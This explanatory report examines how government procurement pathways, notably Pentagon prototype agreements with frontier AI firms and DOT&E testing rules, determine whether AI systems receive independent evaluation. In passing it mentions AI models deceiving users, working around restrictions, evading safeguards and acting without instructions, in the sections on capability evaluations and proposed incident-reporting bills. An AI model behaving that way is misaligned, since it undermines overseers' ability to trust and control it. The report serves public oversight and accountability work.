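# How procurement and deployment pathways decide which AI systems face independent evaluation

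## What counts as independent evaluation, and how a purchase can require it

Governments obtain artificial intelligence (AI) through ordinary contracts, research agreements, software subscriptions and products into which another company has built a model. Each of these pathways has its own duties to test a system, report on it or submit it to review, so the same model can face an outside test on one pathway and none on another. These differences matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a benefits office and a military headquarters may both use the same one.

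An evaluation is independent when the evaluators did not build the system and are not responsible for buying or deploying it. Companies sometimes use the word more loosely, for example to describe an internal audit department that is separate from the product teams.

### Who does the checking

Vendors usually test their own frontier models, which is the least independent arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a process in which a company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess the safeguards around it. Outside assessors may complement either stage. Company staff know the model best and can inspect all of it, but their employer has a launch date to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, warns that safety teams can face pressure to narrow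 a test or sign off early. It also rejects internal audit departments as too close to the company to give credible assurance.

A buyer's project team is one step further from the vendor. It takes no money from the vendor and knows the job the system has to do. But its members often chose the product themselves, and a poor result would threaten their schedule and reflect badly on their judgment.

Some governments therefore give the task to a separate office. The US Department of Defense has a Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the testing of weapon systems. Under *Title 10* of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, the Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director can give opinions directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. However, the President can remove the Director, and formal independence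 does not guarantee enough staff. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the staff who remained after large cuts in 2025 had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

An outside body, such as a private auditor or a research institute, is the most independent of both the vendor and the buying government, but payment can weaken that independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Some professions treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence, and an audit firm that serves the handful of frontier developers may find it hard to stay below such a limit. Outside evaluators also tend to have less access to the system. Most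 have only "black-box" access, so they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings.

Testing by a separate government office or an outside body counts as independent evaluation, and testing by the vendor or the project team does not. The distinction is based on conflicts of interest rather than skill. A vendor's own team may well find a flaw that an outside auditor with a week of black-box access would miss, but nobody else can tell whether the team looked hard or what it left out of its report.

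### Four different checks

An official who calls an AI system "tested" or "approved" may mean any of four exercises. Suppose an agency buys an assistant that summarizes intelligence reports for its analysts.

**Acceptance testing** checks whether the vendor delivered what the contract promised. The agency confirms that the assistant runs, reads the agreed file types and reaches any agreed level of accuracy. If the contract does not specify how often the assistant may invent a source, acceptance testing will not measure how often it does.

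**Security authorization** is an official's approval to run an information system, given after a review of security controls such as login restrictions, protection of stored data and access records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that White House guidance tells civilian agencies to obtain this authorization before they deploy AI. The review can uncover ways secrets might leak, but it does not establish whether the system's summaries are true.

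**Operational testing** gives the system to the kind of people who will use it. For US weapons, the law defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether typical military users would find the item effective and suitable. On major programs, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from conducting the test, except in roles they would also fill in combat. A study based entirely on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not satisfy the requirement. Of the four checks, this is the most likely to reveal that analysts in a hurry stop opening the original reports. It reveals little about situations the testers did not stage, and its results can go out of date because a vendor may replace the model behind the assistant a month later. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to AI systems can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days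 or weeks.

**Evaluation of dangerous capabilities or behavior** concerns the model itself, apart from any one product. Testers check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how readily it deceives users or works around restrictions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, tells evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test. It then tells them to "elicit" the capability, for example by adjusting prompts until the model understands the task and stops refusing it. Poor elicitation can hide an ability, so a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to raise it. A score can also be too high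 if the model has already seen the test questions.

The guide also covers only tests that software can grade. Separate methods are needed to test a model's safeguards with adversarial attacks, study how much the model helps a human user, and measure how it tends to behave. None of these would show the agency how well its analysts will work with the assistant on a busy night.

A well-run operational test of the assistant, in turn, will probably not uncover an ability to write attack code, because no analyst will ask it to write any. An agency that tests its own product carefully therefore still depends on someone else to evaluate the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model can be fully credible only if the model has also been audited. They are equally wary of drawing conclusions about a whole system or organization from an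 examination of the model in isolation.

### What makes a check compulsory

A duty to evaluate usually depends on a purchase's legal category, so whoever decides the category often decides whether evaluation is required. The fact that places a purchase in a category is the trigger. Four triggers account for most of these duties in American and European law.

US law reserves its strictest operational testing rules for a "major defense acquisition program". PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the statute, under which a program qualifies by cost if the Secretary of Defense expects it to need more than $1 billion for research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. Congress set those figures in December 2025; the old ones were $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars. The definition excludes programs on the rapid prototyping,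 rapid fielding and software pathways, whatever their cost. The cost test also excludes "automated information systems", whether the government buys them as products or as services. A chatbot subscription would probably count as one, so it could grow to any size without crossing the threshold. The Secretary can still designate such a program as major, and the Director can do so for the purposes of test oversight.

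Rules for one type of contract may not apply to another. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf says some experimental and research contracts might not require any testing or risk assessment.

Civilian agencies in the United States have extra oversight duties when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. Each agency decides which of its own systems get this label. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had failed to apply it to its chatbot, VA GPT, because leaders had likened AI chat tools to a search engine. As long as the department relied on that comparison, the extra duties did not apply to the chatbot. Washington Technology's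 *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) reports that the inspector general called the comparison flawed.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place certain AI systems or models on the European market, whoever the customer is. For example, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, though in many cases the provider may carry it out without an outside assessor.

Sometimes a product goes unchecked because the rule was written for a different kind of product, rather than because someone evaded it. The US requirement for operational testing, which dates from 1989, forbids covered weapon programs to go beyond "low-rate initial production" until the testing is complete. The U.S. Code defines that phrase as making the minimum quantity of a new system needed to supply articles for tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase in output. This limit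 works for a missile, but a model sold by subscription has no production line, and a vendor can open it to a million users on its first day without reaching the stage at which the law would halt a missile.

Other gaps are deliberate and lawful. Congress chose to exclude rapid fielding from the definition of a major program, so an official who takes that pathway is using an option that legislators provided. Avoidance, in the strict sense, occurs when an official knows that a category fits and picks another to escape the duty. This is hard to prove, and Washington Technology leaves open whether Veterans Affairs mislabeled its tools on purpose. The distinction affects the remedy, because legislators can close an unforeseen gap by writing a new category, but avoidance will continue under any set of categories as long as the people who want the product also choose its category.

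### Writing a check into the purchase

A buyer can also impose a duty where no statute does. In the Lieber Institute article *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), the defense-industry lawyer Anke Allenhöfer explains that a government can make some requirements a condition of entry to the competition and give bidders extra credit for others, such as robustness or ease of audit. The contract can then require the manufacturer to submit to a new legal review whenever an update changes the system beyond a certain threshold, and to make any changes the review calls for. Allenhöfer is writing about reviews under the law of war, but a similar clause could give an outside evaluator access to a model and require a new test after each major update. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing, with the strictest ones for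 fields such as health and defense.

Whether a buyer can get such a clause depends on the pathway. US rules for commercial purchases treat the government like any other customer. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, concludes that the rules are therefore poorly suited to compelling a vendor to disclose training data, model weights or audit logs. Disaster-relief officials faced a similar limit when they used an existing contract to meet a deadline. They told GAO that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the product after award.

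Contract terms have weaknesses even when the buyer obtains them. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, calls the American reliance on them "regulation by contract" and judges it inadequate. The terms bind only the parties that signed, and those parties can amend them in private. Tillipman adds that rights and remedies depend on who holds the contract, which legal instrument governs it and how the model reaches the user. Tillipman's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, published in Washington Technology, describes several of the legal routes. A frontier model can reach a government user by at least six routes, counting both legal and technical ones.

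| Pathway | How the model reaches the user |
|---|---|
| Standard contract | The agency sets its own requirements and negotiates terms under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts. |
| Commercial purchase | The agency buys something of a kind that the vendor sells to the general public, largely on the vendor's usual terms. The AI may arrive as an upgrade to office software that the agency already licenses. |
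| Other transaction agreement (OTA) | A US agency and a company negotiate an agreement for research, a prototype or follow-on production outside the FAR. |
| Rapid fielding | A US defense program follows a shortened process, part of the "middle tier of acquisition", to put a system into use within about five years. |
| Cloud service or API | The model stays on a company's servers. Staff open it in a browser, or the agency's software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). |
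| Another company's system | A contractor builds the model into its own product. The government may have no agreement with the model's developer. |

These pathways overlap because some are types of legal agreement and others are means of delivery. For example, an agency can use an OTA to pay for a cloud service. One model can also enter government through several pathways at once. Anthropic signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its Claude model separately reached classified networks inside software from the contractor Palantir, as Tillipman recounts.

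### Four questions for any pathway

Four questions make it possible to compare a Pentagon prototype with a chatbot subscription or a sale on the EU market:

1. What triggers a check?
2. Who carries it out?
3. What exactly does the checker examine: the model, the finished system or the use?
4. Can the checker stop deployment?

The last question rarely has a yes-or-no answer, as the powers of the Pentagon's Director of testing illustrate. Under the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the Director has approved the test plan in writing. The department cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the Director has reported on the results and the defense committees of Congress have received the report. Once they have it, the department may proceed even if the Director judges the system ineffective. If the department decides to put the system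 into operational use before the final production decision, the Director must send the report as soon as practicable.

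## Prototype agreements between the Pentagon and four AI companies

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes based on frontier AI. In July it signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). All four were other transaction agreements (OTAs), which the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not cover. The parties were free to agree on an independent evaluation, but the law on OTAs did not require one and the public notices do not mention one.

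### What the Pentagon published

The Department of War, as the present administration calls the Department of Defense, announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. It legally committed $1,999,998 at signing, which is 1 percent of the maximum. In July the department announced the same figures for Google. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, two entries in a commercial database of federal awards, also list these figures for Anthropic and for AIQ Phase LLC, presumably the company through which xAI signed.

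The OpenAI notice describes the agreement's purpose only as addressing national security challenges in "warfighting and enterprise domains". In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, a CDAO official said the company would prototype "agentic workflows", in which AI software carries out a series of steps by itself. OpenAI gave health care for service members, analysis of acquisition data and cyber defense as examples, but a spokesperson said the applications were "yet to be determined". Google planned to supply computing chips, AI agents and access to its data centers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

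The only mention of testing came from a vendor. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was creating a framework for using the company's expertise to "develop and test solutions", which suggests that OpenAI would help test its own work.

Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's one-year schedule with other large Pentagon technology contracts, some of which spread their headline value over a decade. However, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the entry for the OpenAI agreement, shows that by the end of March 2026 the department had extended the work to June 2027 and obligated only about $2 million. The entry lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, which is one dollar more than the original sum and far below $200 million.

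Anthropic had described its award as a two-year agreement, but in February 2026 a dispute over military uses of its models ended in the "apparent cancellation" of its Pentagon contracts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were among eight companies that made further agreements with the Pentagon in May, for work on classified networks. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists July 2027 as the end date of Google's 2025 prototype agreement, and the AIQ Phase entry gives the same end date. Both entries are from August 2025, so they do not show whether either project has produced anything since.

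### How an agreement gets approved

Two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code govern these agreements. Section 4021 contains the general authority for research, and section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, extends it to prototypes.

An official must first have a "prototype project". The definition includes a proof of concept, a business process and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a trial of a commercial chatbot on military paperwork would qualify.

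The project must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants, apart from the government, are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

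Large companies can count as "nontraditional" contractors. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study of how the Pentagon uses OTAs, describes these contractors as entities that do not typically do business with the federal government and includes Microsoft and AstraZeneca among them. HigherGov lists OpenAI as a large business and records significant nontraditional participation in OpenAI's agreement, so the company appears to have qualified under the first condition.

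Larger projects also need written approval from a senior official, who cannot delegate the decision. The amounts include all options, which are extra work the department may choose to buy later.

| Expected cost | Who approves | What the official must find, besides eligibility | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | An OTA is essential to promoting the project's success | None required |
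| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | An OTA is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official | An OTA is essential to critical national security objectives | When the official gives approval |

At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director makes these decisions. If the CDAO expected to spend most of the $200 million on each AI company, the agreements belonged in the first row of the table. Congress had moved approval for that row from the senior procurement executive down to the head of the contracting activity in December 2024, six months before the OpenAI award. None of the officials in the table has to see a test result before approving a prototype, which is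 reasonable when the prototype does not yet exist.

### Which rules fall away

Negotiators of an other transaction agreement (OTA) start from what the Government Accountability Office calls a "blank sheet of paper". A standard contract normally includes Federal Acquisition Regulation clauses that let the government inspect and test what it is buying and that set out how the parties settle disputes. An OTA has such clauses only if the parties write them in. Section 4022 contains no dispute procedure and no explanation of how a losing bidder could protest. HigherGov also lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the federal Cost Accounting Standards.

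Officials must still use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and the government's procurement ethics rules apply. An agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million must normally include a clause letting the head of GAO examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. Companies that have not given any government body audit access in the previous year are exempt, and the head of the contracting activity can waive the clause after notifying Congress and GAO. GAO might discover from these records that nobody tested a prototype, but the clause does not let it order a test or examine the model.

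Section 4021, as published on the government's govinfo site, protects certain information from freedom-of-information requests for five years. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to find out whether an agreement contains a testing clause.

An OTA does not remove testing requirements under other laws. GAO explains that the type of agreement is separate from the acquisition pathway, so the Army could use an OTA for a missile prototype and still have to do the operational testing required for a major program. The AI agreements were too small to trigger that requirement. Even if the department had treated all four as one program, their combined ceiling of $800 million would have been below the $1 billion research threshold for a major program, and the exclusion for automated information systems would probably have applied anyway.

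### Who decides that a prototype succeeded

OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". The chance of follow-on work is one of the main attractions of a prototype OTA for a company. Under section 4022, the Pentagon can award that work without a new competition if it chose the participants competitively and they "successfully completed" the prototype. Since 2022 it has been able to do so even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. HigherGov lists all four AI agreements as competed, so they seem to meet the first condition.

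Moving software from prototype to "production" can simply mean giving it to more people. The U.S. Code defines a follow-on award as one to produce, sustain or "otherwise implement" the results of a prototype for "continued or expanded use". An office that has tried an assistant with 200 people could therefore use such an award to provide it to 200,000.

The department determines whether the prototype succeeded. Section 4022 does not define success or require an outside test before that decision. For a follow-on award above $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that the project meets the legal conditions, including successful completion. But this official may be the head of acquisition for a military service, and can rely entirely on the project team's account.

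The Army's augmented-reality headset shows that a prototype can succeed without establishing that the system is ready for large-scale production. GAO reports that the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion to adapt a commercial headset for soldiers. Hardware and software problems caused delays, and the Army later reduced the program and planned a new competition for a redesigned version.

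### What GAO could and could not find out

The headset was one of thousands of purchases made through OTAs. The Pentagon obligated $1.8 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. GAO attributes over $16 billion of the 2024 total to prototypes and $2 billion to production. The administration wants the department to use OTAs more. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on the software pathway, and an executive order in April gave them preference in defense acquisition generally. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) compared the first half of 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found no real increase, though the orders were still very recent.

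The Pentagon cannot tell how many of its prototypes became products in use, because a successful prototype can also lead to a standard contract and the Pentagon does not systematically track those. Comparing the $16 billion with the $2 billion therefore does not show that few prototypes reach production. GAO recommended tracking the standard contracts that follow prototypes, and the department agreed. Even a complete count would measure only purchases, and a prototype can lead to a large purchase without working well.

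GAO also looked at 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTAs, and ten of them planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials told GAO they liked the flexibility of OTAs while working out what to build, but standard contracts let them see the contractor's costs more clearly and reduced the risk of overpaying. GAO chose the 18 programs from Army missile defense, Army long-range weapons and space systems, and warns that they do not represent all OTA projects. These findings do not concern AI subscriptions, and the officials' reasons for switching were about money rather than testing.

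### Does the freedom to require a test lead to tests?

Defenders of OTAs have a good case. Companies have told GAO that they avoid defense work because of slow awards, disputes over intellectual property and the cost of setting up a special accounting system for the government. An OTA can remove these obstacles. A frontier developer with plenty of commercial customers can easily turn down a government contract it dislikes, and if it does, the Pentagon will have no access to the model and cannot test it.

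The four AI companies fit the argument that OTAs attract newcomers, but it is harder to say how well OTAs do this overall because the Pentagon lacks comprehensive data on nontraditional contractors' participation. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, four traditional defense companies, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, directly received about $8.2 billion in OTA obligations, according to GAO's figures. Much of the rest went through organizations that manage groups of contractors and pass most of the money on to them.

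Defenders can also point out that a prototype is a kind of test, since the department can try a product on a modest scale before committing to a large purchase. Because the parties write their own terms, they can agree on more demanding tests than a standard contract would include. The CDAO could ask for access to a model's internal workings, hire an outside laboratory to attack its safeguards and make the next payment depend on the results.

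However, the project team would have to ask for such a clause, and it gains little by paying an outsider who may recommend against expanding the prototype. The company will probably resist giving outside evaluators deep access to a valuable model. The $2 million is a weak incentive to agree, although the prospect of the remaining $198 million may be a stronger one. The CDAO announced the four awards as a way to accelerate the adoption of AI. An office with that mission might still want a hard test, since a public failure would slow adoption, but the delay caused by testing will come first.

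GAO's 18 programs offer some indirect evidence. Their officials could have negotiated better access to cost information inside a production OTA, but more than half planned to use a standard contract instead, perhaps because ready-made protections were easier than bargaining for each one. If officials do this with costs, where the government has decades of experience, they are unlikely to design a rigorous AI evaluation from scratch for every agreement. A standard testing clause that officials could omit only with written reasons would probably produce more tests than leaving the decision to them, as happens now. It would not necessarily drive away companies that object mainly to the accounting rules.

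### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a different remedy, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon, whether they work under an OTA or another kind of agreement. According to Vincent, the Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to issue regulations. The contractors would then have to describe their security practices, who has access to their model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions.

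They would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model, starting when they discovered that the issue was material. At least once every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information they had given was still accurate and complete. The bill also provides for voluntary security guidance.

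These duties would apply to companies with AI deals "worth $100 million or more", according to Vincent's paraphrase, which adds that the bill contains other caveats. This wording leaves unclear how the threshold would apply to the 2025 agreements. If "worth" refers to the ceiling, each agreement qualifies at twice the threshold. If it refers to money obligated, an agreement with $2 million obligated reaches 2 percent of the threshold, and none of the four companies qualifies. HigherGov's database also lists OpenAI's potential award value as less than $2 million, although the department's notice lists $200 million.

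Section 4022 has a clearer formula, since it counts what the department expects a project to cost, including all options. That formula would cover the four agreements if the Pentagon actually expected each to exceed $100 million. Regulators would also have to decide whether to add up a company's separate deals, because otherwise the Pentagon and a vendor could stay under the threshold by signing several smaller ones. No formula based on money will track danger closely, since a $2 million pilot that helps plan cyber operations may deserve more scrutiny than a $150 million deal for office software.

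Even a company that clearly qualified would be reporting on itself. It could report only what its staff had found, and the seven-day reporting period would not begin until the company had discovered that a problem was material. A developer that tested its model carelessly might have nothing to report and could truthfully certify that every 90 days. But the reports would include events that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee copying the weights. The Pentagon could also use a company's report to decide what to test next, though in Vincent's account the bill would not require it to test anything.

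Another 2026 proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a Texas congressman offered to a defense bill in June, contains only guidance on insider threats and states that no contractor has to follow it. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has similar reporting deadlines to her later proposal, which Defense One (2026) gives as three days for security breaches and seven for concerning model behavior, but it has no dollar threshold. It would cover any company that provides a frontier model to the department under a contract or "other agreement", a phrase broad enough to include an OTA with $2 million obligated.

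The earlier bill would also require the department to complete realistic developmental and operational testing, as appropriate to the application, before deploying AI for "high-consequence" purposes such as lethal targeting or offensive cyber operations. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the deployment in writing. The department would normally have to send Congress a summary of the testing 15 days before the first deployment of each category of application. However, the bill's approval rules do not require the testers to be independent of the project, so the team that ordered a prototype could also test it.

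## Rapid fielding and the Pentagon's independent test office

Section 4171 of Title 10 contains the strongest testing requirement in US defense procurement. A covered weapon program cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing, which the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees. The program's managers cannot skip this testing, although the Pentagon and a company can leave testing out of a prototype agreement. Congress has exempted the pathways meant for software and quick fielding from the requirement, so outside testing on those pathways depends largely on department policy and on how many programs DOT&E has the staff to watch.

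### What the Director controls

Congress created the Director's office in 1983 after a Senate vote of 91 to 5, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The office rarely runs tests itself. Each military service has its own operational test agency, which gives a system to troops and records what happens. The Director's staff review the test plan and analyze the results.

The Director approves the test plan and decides how many units a major program must buy for testing, so the program cannot save money by testing too few. The program pays for the tests from its own budget. Under the U.S. Code, a contractor that helped develop or build the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. When testing ends, the Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the Secretary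 of Defense, who can attach comments but cannot edit it.

The law requires the program to complete the test, but not to pass it. The Director can delay testing by refusing to approve a weak plan, and a critical report may persuade Congress to cut the program's funding.

This procedure is built around a physical product. The number of units to test means little for a cloud model, because every user sends requests to the same service. In addition, the production limit applies only to programs that acquire a weapon system and to elements of the ballistic missile defense system. AI that helps an interceptor pick out a warhead could therefore fall under the limit, but a writing assistant for headquarters staff would not.

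Congress has also made it easier to buy software by subscription, which has no production stage for the law to halt. Field (2025) notes in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* that the defense act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon permanent authority for "consumption-based" purchases, in which it pays for what it uses. A pilot bought this way can grow into a department-wide service simply through increased use, which raises the monthly bill.

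### Two faster pathways

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 for systems that the military could prototype or field within about five years. A rapid prototyping program must demonstrate a working prototype in an operational environment and leave troops with some usable capability. Rapid fielding is for proven technology, so production should begin within six months.

The software acquisition pathway followed in 2019. A program on it plans the work with future users, then builds the software in short cycles. Within a year of first committing money, the program must show that the software is fit for operational use, and it must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year.

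Neither kind of program counts as a major defense acquisition program, so the duties in section 4171 do not apply. Both pathways also bypass much of the Pentagon's formal process for approving military requirements.

Programs on these pathways still do some testing. A team that releases software every few weeks may test far more often than a missile program does. DOT&E can also add a program to its oversight list, which brings its staff into the planning and analysis. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But this oversight is less secure than oversight required by law. GAO has asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programs in some form.

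The Army's augmented-reality headset shows what such oversight can contribute. The headset is not primarily an AI product, but it uses some machine learning, mainly for training simulations. It entered the middle tier as a rapid prototyping effort in 2018, and the Army added a rapid fielding effort two years later. In 2022 soldiers used the headset in an operational test under DOT&E's oversight. According to DOT&E's annual report for that year, most of them had at least one symptom such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. On some firing ranges they also hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment. The Army then paid for a redesign.

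An acceptance test of the display's resolution or battery life would probably have missed these problems, because they appeared when soldiers wore the headset for long periods and tried to fight in it. An AI assistant could similarly pass a benchmark and still fail its users. The headset got its operational test because the Army and DOT&E planned one, and a program outside section 4171 might not get the same attention from an office with fewer people.

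### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of DOT&E. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions* reports that his memo limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and gave officials seven days to end its contractor support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year.

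According to GAO, authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment team went from 10 positions to 5 and back up to 9, but the land warfare team fell from 19 to 4 and regained only 1.

The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that the office had removed 94 of 251 programs from oversight in August 2025, including a new Army assault helicopter and several missile-warning systems. That would leave 157 programs, fewer than GAO's 173, so the two counts probably differ in date or method. Section 4171 still applies to any covered major program removed from the oversight list, so the list matters most for middle-tier and other programs that DOT&E oversees by choice.

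In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department was ending public release of the testing reports. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, now keeps an archive of earlier annual reports and oversight lists because, it says, the department has made them much harder to find. Congress can still receive unpublished reports, but outside researchers will find it harder to learn whether a particular AI system had an operational test.

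### The department's reasons

In his memo, Hegseth cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and he blamed them for slowing weapons deployment. Supporters of the cuts can also argue that the services already have professional testers, so a second group in the Pentagon repeats some of their work.

The argument about speed has some merit. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some of the office's processes. In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO recommended making testing more iterative, with testers involved in a program's acquisition strategy and users giving feedback throughout. The department fully accepted seven of that report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. However, involving testers earlier and more often requires enough staff. The cuts also caused delays, as a work stoppage on a support contract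 disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. Staff who oversee classified programs had trouble finding secure places to work.

GAO's findings of overload and lost expertise are harder to reconcile with the claim of duplication. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These employees have an interest in a larger office, so GAO could not treat their view as neutral. But within about seven months the department restored 15 of the 59 civilian positions it had cut, which suggests that at least some of those jobs were necessary. Warren and Norcross say that the department refused to give Congress the internal review or any analysis behind the savings.

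The services' testers are a better substitute than a vendor's staff or a project team. They know the equipment and already do most of the fieldwork. But they work for the same service that wants the system, and its leaders may have promised Congress a delivery date. The Director can disagree with any service without risking a career in it.

Even if the $300 million estimate is right, the annual saving is small compared with the investment in systems removed from the oversight list, which Warren and Norcross put at $74.5 billion or more. One year's saving is about 0.4 percent of that amount, although the purchases will take many years and testing would not prevent every costly failure.

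The loss of expertise may be a particular problem for AI. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* lists AI and autonomy among the fields where the Pentagon's test workforce and methods must keep pace. DOT&E has also called on the department to recruit and retain people with skills in AI, software engineering and data analysis. A small office will struggle to hire such people while assigning its remaining staff to weapons they have never worked on.

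DOT&E staff also told GAO they were concerned that the military departments could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. (In a live-fire test, testers fire real munitions to see how well a vehicle protects its crew or how much damage a weapon does.) GAO did not report how many programs, if any, had done this. Many programs presumably use the middle tier for its intended purpose, but even a program that chooses it for speed loses the test requirement.

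### An alternative to the big test

In December 2025 Congress created another exception to section 4171. Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces, requires the department to establish an "alternative test and evaluation pathway". The pathway replaces a single large test before full production with continuous data collection.

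The service's testers write one strategy that covers both engineering tests and tests with users. They also plan how to collect raw data from prototypes, fielded equipment and the contractor's own tests. The service needs a process for independently validating the contractor's data only "if needed". The government must own all the raw test data and keep them available to DOT&E.

Programs on this pathway are exempt from initial operational testing under section 4171 and do not need the master test plan that the Director would normally approve. If a program is on the oversight list, DOT&E has unrestricted access to its data and must evaluate them independently throughout the program's life. However, the Director cannot demand a particular test or require the program to obtain approval before it tests.

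| | Major program under section 4171 | Middle tier or software pathway | Alternative test pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does section 4171 require an initial operational test? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the Director approve the test plan? | Yes | Not under section 4171 | No, and the Director may not require it |
| What gives DOT&E a role? | The law | The program's place on the oversight list | The program's place on the oversight list |
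| Can full production have to wait for the Director's report? | Yes | Not under section 4171 | Probably not, since no final test is required |

The last two columns can overlap, because a program on the software pathway may also have to use the alternative test pathway.

For software, this approach could produce better evidence than the old one. A single test goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model, whereas continuous data might show that error rates rose after the change. But DOT&E can analyze only the data that someone has collected. Suppose a service never tests its new AI planning tool with communications jammed. The Director could point out the omission and report it to Congress, but could not order the test. Under section 4171, the Director could have refused to approve the plan until the service added that test.

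The Secretary can designate programs for the alternative pathway once the department has issued guidance, which was due in mid-June 2026. The pathway also automatically covers any program "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after December 18, 2025. Field describes section 218 as giving some software programs access to alternative pathways without guaranteeing it, but the statute's wording is stronger for the programs covered automatically, which "shall be exempt". It is unclear which programs fall into this group, because almost every modern weapon relates to software in some way.

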